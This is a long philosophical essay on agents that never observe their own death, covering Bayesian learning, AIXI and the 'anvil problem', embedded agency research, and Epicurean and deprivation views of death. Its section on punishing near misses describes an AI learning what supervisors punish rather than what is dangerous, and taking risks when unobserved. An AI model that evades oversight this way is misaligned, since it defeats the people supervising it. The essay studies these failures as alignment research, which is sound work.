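# Never observing one's own death: Epicurus, survivorship bias, quantum immortality and artificial agents

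## What an agent that learns only from observations can know

An observer can record only what happens while it exists. A diary never contains its author's death, and a machine that logs its own sensor readings has no reading from after its destruction. People have drawn different conclusions from this. The Greek philosopher Epicurus concluded that death is nothing to us. Researchers who study catastrophes concluded that a long record without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, since a bad enough disaster would have left nobody to keep the record. Some readers of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens on some branch of the world, have concluded that one should expect to survive a deadly gamble. In artificial intelligence, the worry is that a program that learns from its own observations, which never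 include its own destruction, will handle that possibility wrongly when it makes decisions.

People can observe the deaths of others, though not their own. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, according to official figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). Those deaths could be counted because other people survived to count them. At the end of the year, each of the 275 million had either a personal record of surviving it or no record at all, and more careful record-keeping would not have changed that. People know that they will die because they have seen others die and know something about bodies. How far an artificial agent could make a similar inference depends on how it learns.

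### Agents, percepts and Bayesian learning

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each time step, the agent picks an *action* and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image or a line of text) and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's *history* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the *agent* as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every history. The *environment* assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action.

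Under this definition, the policy takes as input only histories that end in a percept. If no percept arrives after an action, the policy has no input and the cycle halts, which Martin and colleagues think it natural to call a kind of death. No percept announces this death unless a designer adds one for the purpose, and the agent never learns which entry in its history was the last.

An agent that must learn its environment's probabilities starts with a *hypothesis space*, the set of possible worlds to which it gives nonzero probability. Its initial probabilities for these worlds are its *prior*, and its probabilities after taking its history into account are its *posterior*. A world outside the hypothesis space has probability zero whatever the agent observes, so the choice of hypothesis space can matter as much as any later evidence.

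Bayes' rule gives the step from prior to posterior. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

A hypothesis gains probability to the extent that the evidence was more likely under it than under the agent's hypotheses taken together. For example, an agent that can pull a lever might consider two possible worlds. In the first, the lever gives a point at every pull; in the second, it gives a point half the time and zero otherwise. The agent starts with probability 1/2 for each, pulls the lever and gets a point. That result had probability 1 in the first world and 1/2 in the second, so its overall probability was 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The probability of the first world therefore rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. A second point would raise it to 4/5. A single zero at any stage would reduce it to 0 permanently, because a zero cannot happen in the first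 world. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents that learn this way, treats the procedure as a generalisation of the philosopher Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation, since evidence can either refute a hypothesis outright or only make it less probable.

The unlucky outcome in this example is a percept, so the agent sees the zero and can update on it. If the unlucky outcome were instead the agent's destruction, it would deliver no percept, and the agent could never apply the rule to it.

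Choosing an action also requires the notion of *expected value*, which is the average of what the action's possible outcomes are worth, each weighted by its probability given that the agent takes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which calls this quantity expected utility, illustrates it with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, which averages to 4. So one should carry it. But suppose the numbers change while their order stays the same, so that carrying the umbrella is worth 4, staying dry without it 8 and getting wet 2. Leaving it at home now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The calculation therefore requires a number for each outcome, not just a ranking, and this will matter a good deal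 when the worst outcome is the agent's own end. An agent that acts over many steps averages the total of its future rewards, usually with distant rewards counting for less than near ones.

### AIXI, and why experiment does not help

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it informally. Its hypothesis space contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, rewards included. Its prior favours simple environments by halving an environment's starting weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it receives percepts. If the environments are deterministic programs, this means eliminating those that contradict the history, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial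 Intelligence* (2012) explains. AIXI then takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining environments. It will not do best in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward across all of them under the same prior. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation.

AIXI is not itself computable, so it appears in none of the worlds it considers. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that an agent with no place for itself in its world model would drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, which the Alignment Forum lists as the anvil problem. Some of AIXI's hypotheses also give the possible next percepts probabilities that sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall, called the *measure loss*, as a probability of death. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, called *normalisation*,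 would remove it.

An agent cannot reliably learn which actions are fatal by trying them. Suppose two worlds differ only in which of two buttons destroys the agent. Any history that ends before the first press is equally likely in both worlds, so it doesn't change the probability the agent assigns to either, and after a wrong press there is no agent left to update. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses the general problem of traps, parts of an environment that an agent can enter but never leave. No algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid traps in an arbitrary environment, so any such guarantee requires prior knowledge of the environment. Algorithms that explore at random do especially badly, since they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

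An agent is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour approaches the best possible in the long run, whichever of a broad class of environments it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that such an agent has to keep exploring, and that this dooms it if the environment contains something fatal. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Depending on its prior and on what it has observed, it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. That is probably sensible, but it means that AIXI's beliefs about the untried button depend on its prior and on any indirect evidence it has, such as a wiring diagram or the wreck of another machine.

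### The two-button choice

A simple invented case shows the difficulty. An agent presses one of two buttons, once, and then the run ends. SAFE gives 6 points. RISKY gives 10 points with probability 1/2 and otherwise destroys the agent, which then gets nothing. The agent knows all of this.

SAFE is worth 6 points and RISKY is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5, so SAFE is better by one point. The run ends after one press either way, so the agent loses no later earnings if it is destroyed. If it had a long and profitable run ahead, the case for SAFE would be stronger.

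We can also compute the value of RISKY by *conditioning on survival*, which means computing probabilities only over the outcomes in which the agent still exists. RISKY has only one such outcome, and it yields 10 points, so RISKY looks worth 10, four more than SAFE.

Conditional probabilities depend on the condition, sometimes heavily. In the United States, someone picked at random from the whole population had about a 0.9% probability of dying during 2000. For someone picked from those aged 75 or over, the probability was about 8.2%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For someone picked from those still alive at the end of the year, it was zero. That zero is correct, but it would not have helped a person deciding in January whether to see a doctor.

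Ten is also the only figure an agent could learn from pressing RISKY. Suppose a thousand agents press RISKY and another thousand press SAFE. The SAFE group collects 6,000 points and the RISKY group about 5,000. About 500 of the agents that pressed RISKY survive, and they all report 10 points. Someone who had only the agents' reports would press RISKY, unless they also knew that a thousand agents had started.

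*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a similar case, a "perilous" environment in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 each time. The second gives 2, but each use has a 1/2 chance of ending the run instead. Rewards lose half their weight with each step, so a reward of 1 counts for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on. Always taking the first action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking the second is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because each step halves the weight once for the delay and again for the risk. If the calculation leaves out the risk, the second action is worth 2, twice as much as the first, so the preference reverses as it does with the two buttons.

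### Four questions about one calculation

The story of the two buttons stipulated everything that an agent would normally have to work out. Write p for the chance of surviving a press of RISKY, and d for what destruction is worth in points. RISKY is then worth

p × 10 + (1 − p) × d,

and the story set p to 1/2 and d to 0. Without those stipulations, four different questions arise, and arguments about death tend to run them together.

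The second term, (1 − p) × d, appears in the agent's calculation only if the agent can represent its own end. If its hypothesis space contains no world where pressing a button stops its percepts, the agent can't include that term, however well it predicts everything else.

Even if it can, it still needs a value for d, the worth of the end. The story set d to zero, and the verdict depends on that choice. With p at 1/2, RISKY overtakes SAFE as soon as d is greater than 2. Two agents could agree on every fact about the buttons and still press different ones because they disagree about d. And d may not be a number at all. "Death is nothing" might mean that death scores zero, or that a score makes no sense where there is nobody to receive it.

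With d back at 0, RISKY is the better button whenever p is above 0.6, so an agent that does not know p has good reason to want an accurate estimate. If it has pressed buttons of this kind before, it will find that it survived each time. It would find the same record whether p was 0.99 or 0.01, provided it was still there to look. How far this record should change its estimate of p is a separate question from what value to assign to destruction.

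Finally, the value an agent assigns to a choice depends on which outcomes it averages over. An agent might represent its destruction, value it at zero, know that p is exactly 1/2, and still arrive at 10 because it discards the outcomes in which it no longer exists before averaging. Some readers of the many-worlds interpretation recommend nearly the same thing, arguing that people will only ever find themselves on branches where they are alive. An agent that reasons this way may have every fact about the buttons right, so observing them further won't settle whether it should reason this way.

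## The anvil problem: a world model without the agent's own end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, raised the anvil problem in a blog comment. He was replying to a suggestion that enough computing power would make it possible to build a working AI from AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that searches only programs with length at most l and running time at most t per step. Yudkowsky argued that both AIXI and AIXItl would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads to see what happened, because neither can represent the possibility that an outside event could change how it computes. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) makes the case at greater length in a dialogue between "Rob B", who presents Yudkowsky's arguments and adds some of his own, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

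The charge combines a claim about what AIXI can represent with a prediction about what it will do, and the claim is better supported.

### What the boundary leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic", meaning that they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels, sending actions and receiving percepts. People often compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running him. Bensinger calls the boundary between agent and environment a Cartesian barrier, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

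Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs percepts. The program can include laws of physics, a laboratory, an anvil on a shelf and a robot with a camera. From its percepts, AIXI could learn that the robot has a computer inside it, and that holding a magnet against a certain fuse slows the robot's right arm. But the calculation that chooses the actions takes place outside the program, on the agent's side of the barrier, and AIXI's equation assumes that it will take place again at the next step, with the agent's memories intact. So AIXI can have a hypothesis that predicts in detail how the anvil will flatten the computer, and still plan what to do afterwards.

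In Bensinger's account, the hypotheses also include no end to the percepts, since every program always predicts another. Strictly, this is not true of AIXI as researchers now usually define it, because of the measure loss. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as a chance of death, while *Value Under Ignorance* by Wyeth and Hutter treats ignorance as an equally possible interpretation. The anvil argument is clearest for an agent that always expects another percept, so that case comes first.

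Why would such an agent drop the anvil? Suppose it earns 1 point per step and has 100 steps left. It gives some small probability q to the hypothesis that a blow to its casing would unlock 10 points per step from then on, after one step with no reward. If the hypothesis is false, the agent expects to lose only that one step. The experiment is then worth

q × 990 + (1 − q) × 99,

against 100 for leaving the anvil alone. It looks worthwhile as soon as q is above 1/891, or about 0.1%. An agent that knew a failed experiment would destroy it would replace the 99 with 0, and would need q to be above about 10%. Between those two figures lies a wide range of long shots that are sensible for an agent that can't die and disastrous for one that can.

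These numbers are invented, but they show that the prediction depends on how much probability AIXI gives to hypotheses on which anvils are rewarding. AIXI gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, including these, but that probability may be far below 1/891. The argument so far gives no reason to think it is large enough.

### One missing event, either button

The same problem arises in the two-button choice, where SAFE gives 6 points and RISKY gives an even chance of 10 points or destruction. Suppose the agent has seen the wiring diagram and knows that half the time RISKY drops a weight onto the box containing its processor. It has no hypothesis in which its percepts stop, so its model must predict some percept and some reward for the moment after the weight lands.

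If that reward is f, RISKY looks worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × f, or 5 + f/2. If every recorded press has given 10 points, the model might continue the pattern and predict 10 again. RISKY then looks worth 10, and the agent presses it. Another model might predict a blank screen and no reward. RISKY then looks worth 5, so the agent presses SAFE, which is the right choice even though this model also leaves out the agent's own end.

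The switch comes at f = 2, the same value as for d, the value of destruction. But d is what the end is worth to the agent, whereas f is a forecast of a reward that will never arrive, and nobody chose its value. When Rob B is asked in the dialogue what AIXI would expect after the anvil struck, he can't say. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory, or, if it had noticed that its lens gets gritty, to see more clearly once the camera was out of the way. It might expect to be able to fly, free of the weight of its body.

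The agent that pressed SAFE was lucky, because a small change to the story would make it choose wrongly. Suppose the run lasts ten presses, RISKY gives 14 points, and the agent expects the blank screen to clear in time for the next press. It then values RISKY at 7 points a press, or 70 for the run, against 60 for SAFE, so it presses RISKY. In fact, pressing RISKY every time is worth just under 14 points in total, because the run will probably end after a press or two. A model that predicted a blank screen and zero reward for ever would value RISKY correctly in both versions of the story, because endless blanks with no reward lead to the same choice as death with d set to zero.

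### Would the simplest hypothesis include an end?

This suggests an easy repair, and Xia proposes several versions of it. One adds a special DEATH symbol to the agent's possible percepts and deletes every hypothesis in which anything but DEATH follows DEATH. Another admits programs that halt. Because AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, it should then come to predict the end at the right moment.

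Bensinger answers that AIXI's preference for simplicity works against it. The shortest program that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far needs an added exception to predict a halt when the anvil lands, and exceptions take up bits. If the exception took 20 bits, the program containing it would start with about a millionth of the weight of the program without it. The two programs make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so no earlier observation can change the ratio of their weights, and the agent observes nothing afterwards.

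Xia objects that a sequence like 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 leads naturally to 2 and then to zeros forever, so an endless null can sometimes be the simple prediction. Rob B grants this but doubts that an agent's experience up to the edge of a cliff would look like that, because it would rise and fall in complicated ways and every run of zeros in it would have ended. He compares the agent to a person who has burned and cut himself in implausible ways all morning while trying to make toast, and who would not conclude from this that one more attempt will make the universe cease to exist.

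A commenter who writes as Cyan disagreed, arguing that a program that simulates the whole physical world, including the camera and computer, needs no exception to predict that a crushed computer stops working. A program in which the agent's experiences continue does need one, because it must treat one lump of matter as special and exempt it from the physics that governs everything else. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every hypothesis to which AIXI gives significant weight already treats that lump as special, since it has to read the agent's percepts from somewhere in the simulated world.

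Both points seem right to me as far as they go, in the sense that neither defeats the other.

After the anvil crushes the place where the program reads off percepts, the program can either output something or output nothing, and the shortest rule could do either. Nobody in the exchange worked out which program is shorter, and the answer may depend on the programming language used to measure length.

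### Punishing near misses

Xia's other defence changes the rewards rather than the hypotheses. Hutter suggests that a human supervisor could watch AIXI and press a reward button when it does well. The supervisor could also take points away as the robot starts to lift the anvil, and give points when it moves back from the edge of a volcano. An agent that expects to lose points for dropping the anvil will avoid dropping it, whether or not it understands why. AIXI also generalises well, so after eight dangerous things that hurt more the closer it got, it should predict that a ninth will do the same.

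The difficulty is that some dangers come without warning. A supervisor can keep a robot safe by punishing it whenever it approaches a cliff, but not if its job is to rescue mountaineers, which requires approaching cliffs. RISKY comes with no warning at all, since a press either earns 10 points or ends the run, and there is no near miss to punish.

Bensinger adds that this training teaches AIXI what its supervisors will punish, which differs from what will destroy it. If a threat is too unusual for them to notice, AIXI will correctly predict no punishment. It may also learn that punishment follows the supervisor's hands moving towards the button, and so try the cliff edge when nobody is there. Small penalties might not deter it if it suspects a large reward at the bottom. To deter it, the expected penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn, and avoiding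 that penalty might then dominate the agent's behaviour.

These replies show only that supervision can fail. Cyan remarked that his own children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago if their parents had not taken precautions and watched them constantly. Bensinger agreed, and said that an agent would need plenty of representative data as well as a place for itself in its own model. Replying to another commenter, Peterdjones, he distinguished two reasons for dropping an anvil on one's own head. A newborn might do it because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, which more experience would fix. He argues that AIXI would do it because its prior is wrong, so more experience would not help. The disagreement is therefore about whether any experience could teach AIXI what it needs to know.

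### Watching a twin

People learn about their own mortality from other people's deaths, but a commenter called cromulented doubted that seeing a similar machine destroyed would teach AIXI about its own destruction. When an anvil destroys machine B, machine A continues to receive percepts, and the wreck of B is just another one of them.

Another commenter, matheist, responded with a stronger version of the idea. Several AIXItl machines share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each can plug into the others and read their percepts. After long enough, the simplest explanation of everything one machine sees might be that the same kind of process produces its own percepts and those of the other machines. If an anvil is then dropped on one machine, the others plug in, read garbage, and infer that they should avoid anvils.

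Bensinger's dialogue gives a deeper reason for doubt. He can watch others die and draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes himself. But AIXItl is longer than l, so it isn't among its own hypotheses, and neither is AIXI among its own. Neither could therefore fully model an identical twin.

Cromulented is right about what A observes, but A may be able to infer more by watching other agents. Suppose an agent watches a hundred twins press RISKY. About fifty of them earn 10 points. Weights crush the rest, and their connections give zeros from then on. If the agent gives enough probability to the hypothesis that its percepts depend on its box in the same way the twins' percepts depended on their boxes, it will set f at zero for all later steps and press SAFE, this time not by luck. It doesn't need a full model of itself to do this, just as people don't need a full model of their own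 brains. But it does need to give that hypothesis a reasonable probability, and whether it will depends on the unresolved question of which programs are shortest.

A variant by itaibn0 makes the inference easier. Suppose a single agent runs on several machines in different cities that share their data. It can learn from repeated experience that when it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that city. Would it then be careless about losing all of them? The commenter lmm asked how the agent would get from "no input from New York" to "my goals are less likely to be met". The reply was that if losing machines didn't affect its goals, even an agent that understood its own hardware perfectly would have no reason to protect them. An agent that earned points in each city would have a reason. It would still have to extrapolate from losing some of its inputs to losing all of them, but that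 is a much smaller step than extrapolating from never having lost any.

### Hutter's reply

Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter on AIXI, wrote in a comment under Bensinger's dialogue that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera will see its own body act, just as people see their own hand when they write on paper. Its search for simple explanations will then lead it to a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Hutter has also pointed out that many people have believed the soul is separate from the body and mostly got along fine.

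The historical comparison shows that a false theory of one's own mind need not lead to reckless behaviour. It is less clear that learning is what keeps people careful. People also feel pain and have an inborn fear of heights, and those who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Believers in an afterlife can still think about death, as Bensinger notes, and most of them wear helmets where heavy things might fall. An artificial agent would have these protections only if somebody built them in, perhaps as a sensor that lowers the reward when something damages the robot's body. Such a sensor would be a version of punishing near misses, with the same weakness against dangers that strike without warning.

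Still, Hutter's reply exposes a gap in the original charge. Because of the boundary, we can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but it doesn't follow that AIXI would destroy itself. To show that, one would have to show that some hypothesis favouring the anvil outweighs the alternatives, and that AIXI's model of its own hardware doesn't stop it from destroying itself. Yudkowsky asserts this when he says "at some point". The arguments in the dialogue make it plausible for some histories but don't establish it for AIXI in general.

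### What the mathematics shows

Much later, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to turn the usual complaints about AIXI into theorems. In a short note announcing the paper, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an agent inside its own environment.

Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and uses its hypotheses only to predict percepts. In a variant called joint AIXI, the hypotheses generate the whole history, so the same rules have to account for both actions and percepts. This is the most direct way to put the agent's behaviour inside its own model. The agent's actions also become evidence, since a hypothesis that predicted the latest action gains weight.

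Joint AIXI can fail to learn even about the simplest environment there is, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1, sees nothing, and receives a reward equal to its choice. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, its predictor never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the entire run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI can't fail in this way because the rule is one of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the correct rewards can never fall below the rule's starting weight.

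The harmful sequences in the proof are not computable and are chosen adversarially. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about its actions. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence if it chose its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

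They prove that with normalisation, the predictor learns any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions, and its probability for the correct next percept approaches 1. They think the result probably doesn't extend to environments involving chance, but the question is open. But normalisation also removes the measure loss, which is how AIXI's probabilities can allow for death, and the theorem applies only to runs in which the percepts never stop. None of these environments contains a fatal action either, so the paper neither confirms nor refutes Yudkowsky's prediction.

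Other designs represent the agent more fully in its own model. *Reflective AIXI* adds hypotheses that can consult a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which makes the agent no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. Those worlds can then contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, although it still assumes unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on it with agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent. These agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. For such an agent, facts about a similar machine can be evidence about itself, the connection Bensinger found missing in the case of the twin. Meulemans and colleagues use this connection to explain how similar agents might cooperate, but do not apply it to the anvil problem.

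In the most extreme model, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. An anvil could overwrite those bits like any others, so the model would need no special rule for the agent's end. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Even an agent that could foresee the overwriting would need a value for d before it could choose a button.

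## Epicurus: death is never experienced, so it is nothing to us

Epicurus (341–270 BC) held that being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who has died. To cure the fear of death, he tells the reader of his *Letter to Menoeceus* to get used to believing that death is nothing to us, because good and evil require awareness and death ends all awareness. He thought that someone who really believed this would enjoy life more, without needing a longer one, because they would stop longing for immortality. He also rejected the excuse that people fear death only because the prospect of it hurts, arguing that it is pointless to dread something that does no harm when it arrives.

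The letter contains two arguments, which are easy to confuse because they share a conclusion. One depends on hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person and pain the only thing bad in itself. Epicurus leaves out some steps, which the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) supplies. Slightly shortened, the argument from sensation is:

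1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for a person only by causing such experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience, and it causes the dead person none.
4. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the dead person.

Epicurus writes in *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of short maxims, that a body broken up into its elements feels nothing, and that what feels nothing is nothing to us.

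The argument from non-existence starts from his remark that while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist:

1. A state can be bad for a person only if the person exists while the state lasts.
2. Nobody exists while dead.
3. So being dead is bad for nobody who is dead.

Either argument could fail without the other. Someone in a dreamless coma exists but feels nothing, so only the argument from sensation applies to the coma. Someone who thinks it is bad to be slandered behind one's back, even if one never finds out, rejects hedonism but can still hold that a person must exist to be harmed.

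The Roman poet Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura* (1916 translation), develops the argument from non-existence furthest. He says a man must exist at the time to suffer misery, and death prevents that. Even if the soul could feel something after leaving the body, it would not concern us, because we are the union of soul and body. Nor would it concern us if the same atoms one day came together and lived again, because the continuity of memory would have been broken.

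Lucretius also argues that people still fear death because they imagine being there to suffer from it. A man who hates the thought of wild animals eating his corpse is imagining himself standing next to it and pitying it. Mourners list what the dead man has lost, such as his house, his wife and the children who ran up to kiss him, but forget to add that he no longer wants any of it.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, doubts that the fear of death comes from trying to imagine being dead. Being totally unconscious is just as impossible to imagine, yet people who dread death don't usually dread unconsciousness. The mourners may not be confused either. The dead man doesn't miss his children, so he isn't suffering, but he may still have lost something.

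### What Epicurus does not claim

Neither argument implies that we won't die or that death is unlikely. Epicurus assumes that we will die, and advises Menoeceus neither to count on the future nor to despair of it. In the two-button choice, his thesis concerns d, the value of being destroyed, and has no bearing on p, the chance of survival. So it is quite different from the claim some people draw from the many-worlds interpretation, that one should expect to survive a deadly gamble.

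The thesis also concerns being dead, not dying. Ebert (2013), in *Good to Die*, distinguishes the process of dying, the event that ends it and the state that follows. Dying is often painful, and pain is the one thing a hedonist has to count as bad, so the argument from sensation doesn't help someone who fears a slow and painful death. Epicurus offers this person some comfort with a separate claim, that evils are either short or mild, but anyone who has watched a long illness may find that hard to accept.

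Both arguments are about the value of death for the person who dies. Cyr points out in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* that there is no puzzle about why a death is bad for friends and family, who are still around to suffer from it.

### Reasons to go on living

Epicurus thought people had reason to go on living even though being dead is not bad. His wise person neither objects to living nor fears the end of life. He scorns anyone who says that it is best never to have been born and next best to die quickly, and asks why such a person, if he means it, is still here. Another saying is that someone with many good reasons for quitting life is a little man in all respects (quoted in *Death is Nothing To Us*, on the enthusiasts' site EpicureanFriends). The classicist James Warren says that Epicureans generally saw suicide as a sign of seriously misguided opinions, though they allowed exceptions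 (passage reproduced in Cassius (2022), *Did Epicurus Commit Suicide Due To His Disease?*).

The cart is an easy case because being run over hurts. A painless death is a harder one. Suppose a woman has swallowed a poison that will kill her painlessly in her sleep, and the only antidote tastes foul. By premise 2 of the argument from sensation, the antidote is slightly bad for her because its taste is a small pain, but the poison isn't bad for her at all because she won't feel its effects.

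Epicurus can still recommend the antidote. He says we should judge pleasures and pains by measuring them against each other, and put up with a pain when a greater pleasure follows. Years of pleasure will follow the antidote, so it is worth the unpleasant taste. But then those years are her reason to take it, and she goes without them if she doesn't. It is hard to see how they could be such a strong reason to take the antidote if losing them is nothing to her.

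Epicurus might reply that extra years add nothing to a life that is already going well. He says the wise person wants the most pleasant time, not just the longest, as a sensible diner doesn't simply take the largest portion. In his view, we all seek freedom from pain and fear, and a creature that has reached it need not look for anything more. Lucretius imagines Nature asking a complaining mortal why he doesn't leave like a guest who has eaten well, and adds that living longer will bring no new pleasures.

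If that is right, a person with a complete life loses nothing by dying, but she also has no reason to take the antidote unless other people need something from her. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on pleasure, a complete life, and death*, defends an Epicurean view meant to remove this tension, partly by giving a higher value to pleasures we produce by exercising our reason. In any case, most people have not reached a complete life, and for them more time would be worth having by Epicurus's own standards.

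Lucretius also offers the consolation that living longer doesn't make death any shorter. Death lasts for ever, so a person who died yesterday will be dead for no less time than one who died years ago. This is true, but the length of death is the wrong thing to measure, because someone who lives ten years longer still has ten more years of life. Nagel remarks that Keats and Tolstoy will both be dead for ever, but Keats missed many years that Tolstoy had.

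### Death as deprivation

Nagel agrees with Epicurus that being dead is not an unpleasant condition. He notes that Bach had more of the good of living than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare hasn't had more of the evil of death than Proust, even though he has been dead longer. People would not much mind being frozen for three hundred years if they could then wake up and carry on, so they don't object to non-existence or unconsciousness as such. Nagel argues that if death is bad, it is bad because of what it takes away, a view philosophers call the deprivation account.

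The account rejects premise 2 of the argument from sensation. Things can be good or bad for us because of the experiences they prevent as well as those they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sedation before surgery, which is good for a patient because it spares him great pain, even if it brings him no pleasure later. Sedating someone just before a joyous occasion would be bad for him because he would miss it. Epicurus would have difficulty objecting to the surgical case, given how much he values freedom from pain.

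Nagel attacks premise 1 as well. He thinks that if your friends betray you, something bad has happened to you even if you never find out. An Epicurean might answer that you could have found out, whereas the dead can't find out anything. To block this answer, John Martin Fischer designed a variation, reported by Cyr, in which a man called White would stop the news from reaching you if anyone tried to tell you. You can't discover the betrayal, and it still seems bad for you. An Epicurean can deny this too, but would then also have to deny that secret violations of privacy, and much else, are bad for you.

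The deprivation account does not need these cases, though, because it works even if pleasure and pain are all that matter. The philosopher Fred Feldman accepts hedonism for the sake of argument and defines the value of an event by a comparison. In Ebert's presentation, it amounts to this:

value of an event for a person = value of her life if it happens − value of her life if it does not.

Ben Bradley defends a similar formula. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 good years and then 5 bad ones. If each good year counts as 1 and each bad year as −1, the remaining years would have added 20 points to her life, so her death has a value of −20. If she would instead have had 25 bad years and then 5 good ones, her death has a value of +20, so the account doesn't imply that every death is bad.

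Ebert objects that Feldman's formula counts what is merely less good as bad. He borrows an example from Aaron Smuts, in which a man named Buridan chooses between two chocolate-chip cookies and greatly enjoys the one he picks. Buridan never learns that the other had an extra chip and would have pleased him slightly more. By Feldman's formula, his choice was bad for him, which is absurd. Ebert concludes that death is almost always good for the one who dies, but often less good than not dying.

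The cookie example is a good reason to be careful with the word "bad", but the comparison still holds, because the other cookie was better and Buridan would have had reason to take it had he known. Nagel has a related worry about which missed goods count as misfortunes. Perhaps death at 82 is no more a misfortune for a human being than blindness is for a mole. Nagel is inclined to think that such a death may still be a misfortune, since life has made us familiar with what we are about to lose, whereas a mole has never known sight.

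### Who loses, and when

Even if a longer life would have been better, the argument from non-existence still applies. The person no longer exists by the time there is anything to miss, so it isn't obvious who has suffered the loss.

Nagel says that death can be a misfortune for the person who was alive. He asks us to imagine an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. We pity the adult he used to be, even though the patient is content and we don't pity ordinary infants. In the same way, Nagel thinks, a dead man can be unfortunate because of the life he had and could have gone on having. This requires that the person once existed, so Beethoven's childlessness was not a misfortune for the children he never had.

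Cyr reports the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's objection that the injured patient still exists and is plausibly the same person as the adult, which may be why we feel that someone has lost something. The obvious response is to look for cases in which the victim is dead. Nussbaum later allowed that burning the *Aeneid* when Virgil died would have changed the significance of his life's work, and Cyr finds it plausible that this would have been bad for Virgil. A convinced Epicurean will reply that Virgil would not have been around to be affected. Fischer calls this sort of disagreement a stalemate. More examples are unlikely to end it, because each side judges them by the principle the examples were supposed to test.

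Another question is when the loss takes place. Neil Feit and Bradley put it after death, during the time when the person would have been enjoying what she has lost. That seems right for someone who slept through a party, since she was worse off while the party was going on. It is less clear for the dead, because a sleeper with no pleasures or pains has a welfare level of zero, while a corpse, like a bag of concrete, seems to have no level at all. If so, there is nothing to subtract from the level she would have had. One could instead put the harm before death, while she has the desires that death will thwart, as George Pitcher's work suggests. This means giving up hedonism, and it implies that a death next year is already harming her now.

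Many deprivationists prefer Feldman's answer because it doesn't give the loss a date. On his view, calling a death bad means that the person's whole life contains less good than it would otherwise have contained. If this comparison of two totals is true, it is true at all times. Similarly, in Nagel's example, Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though not at any particular time.

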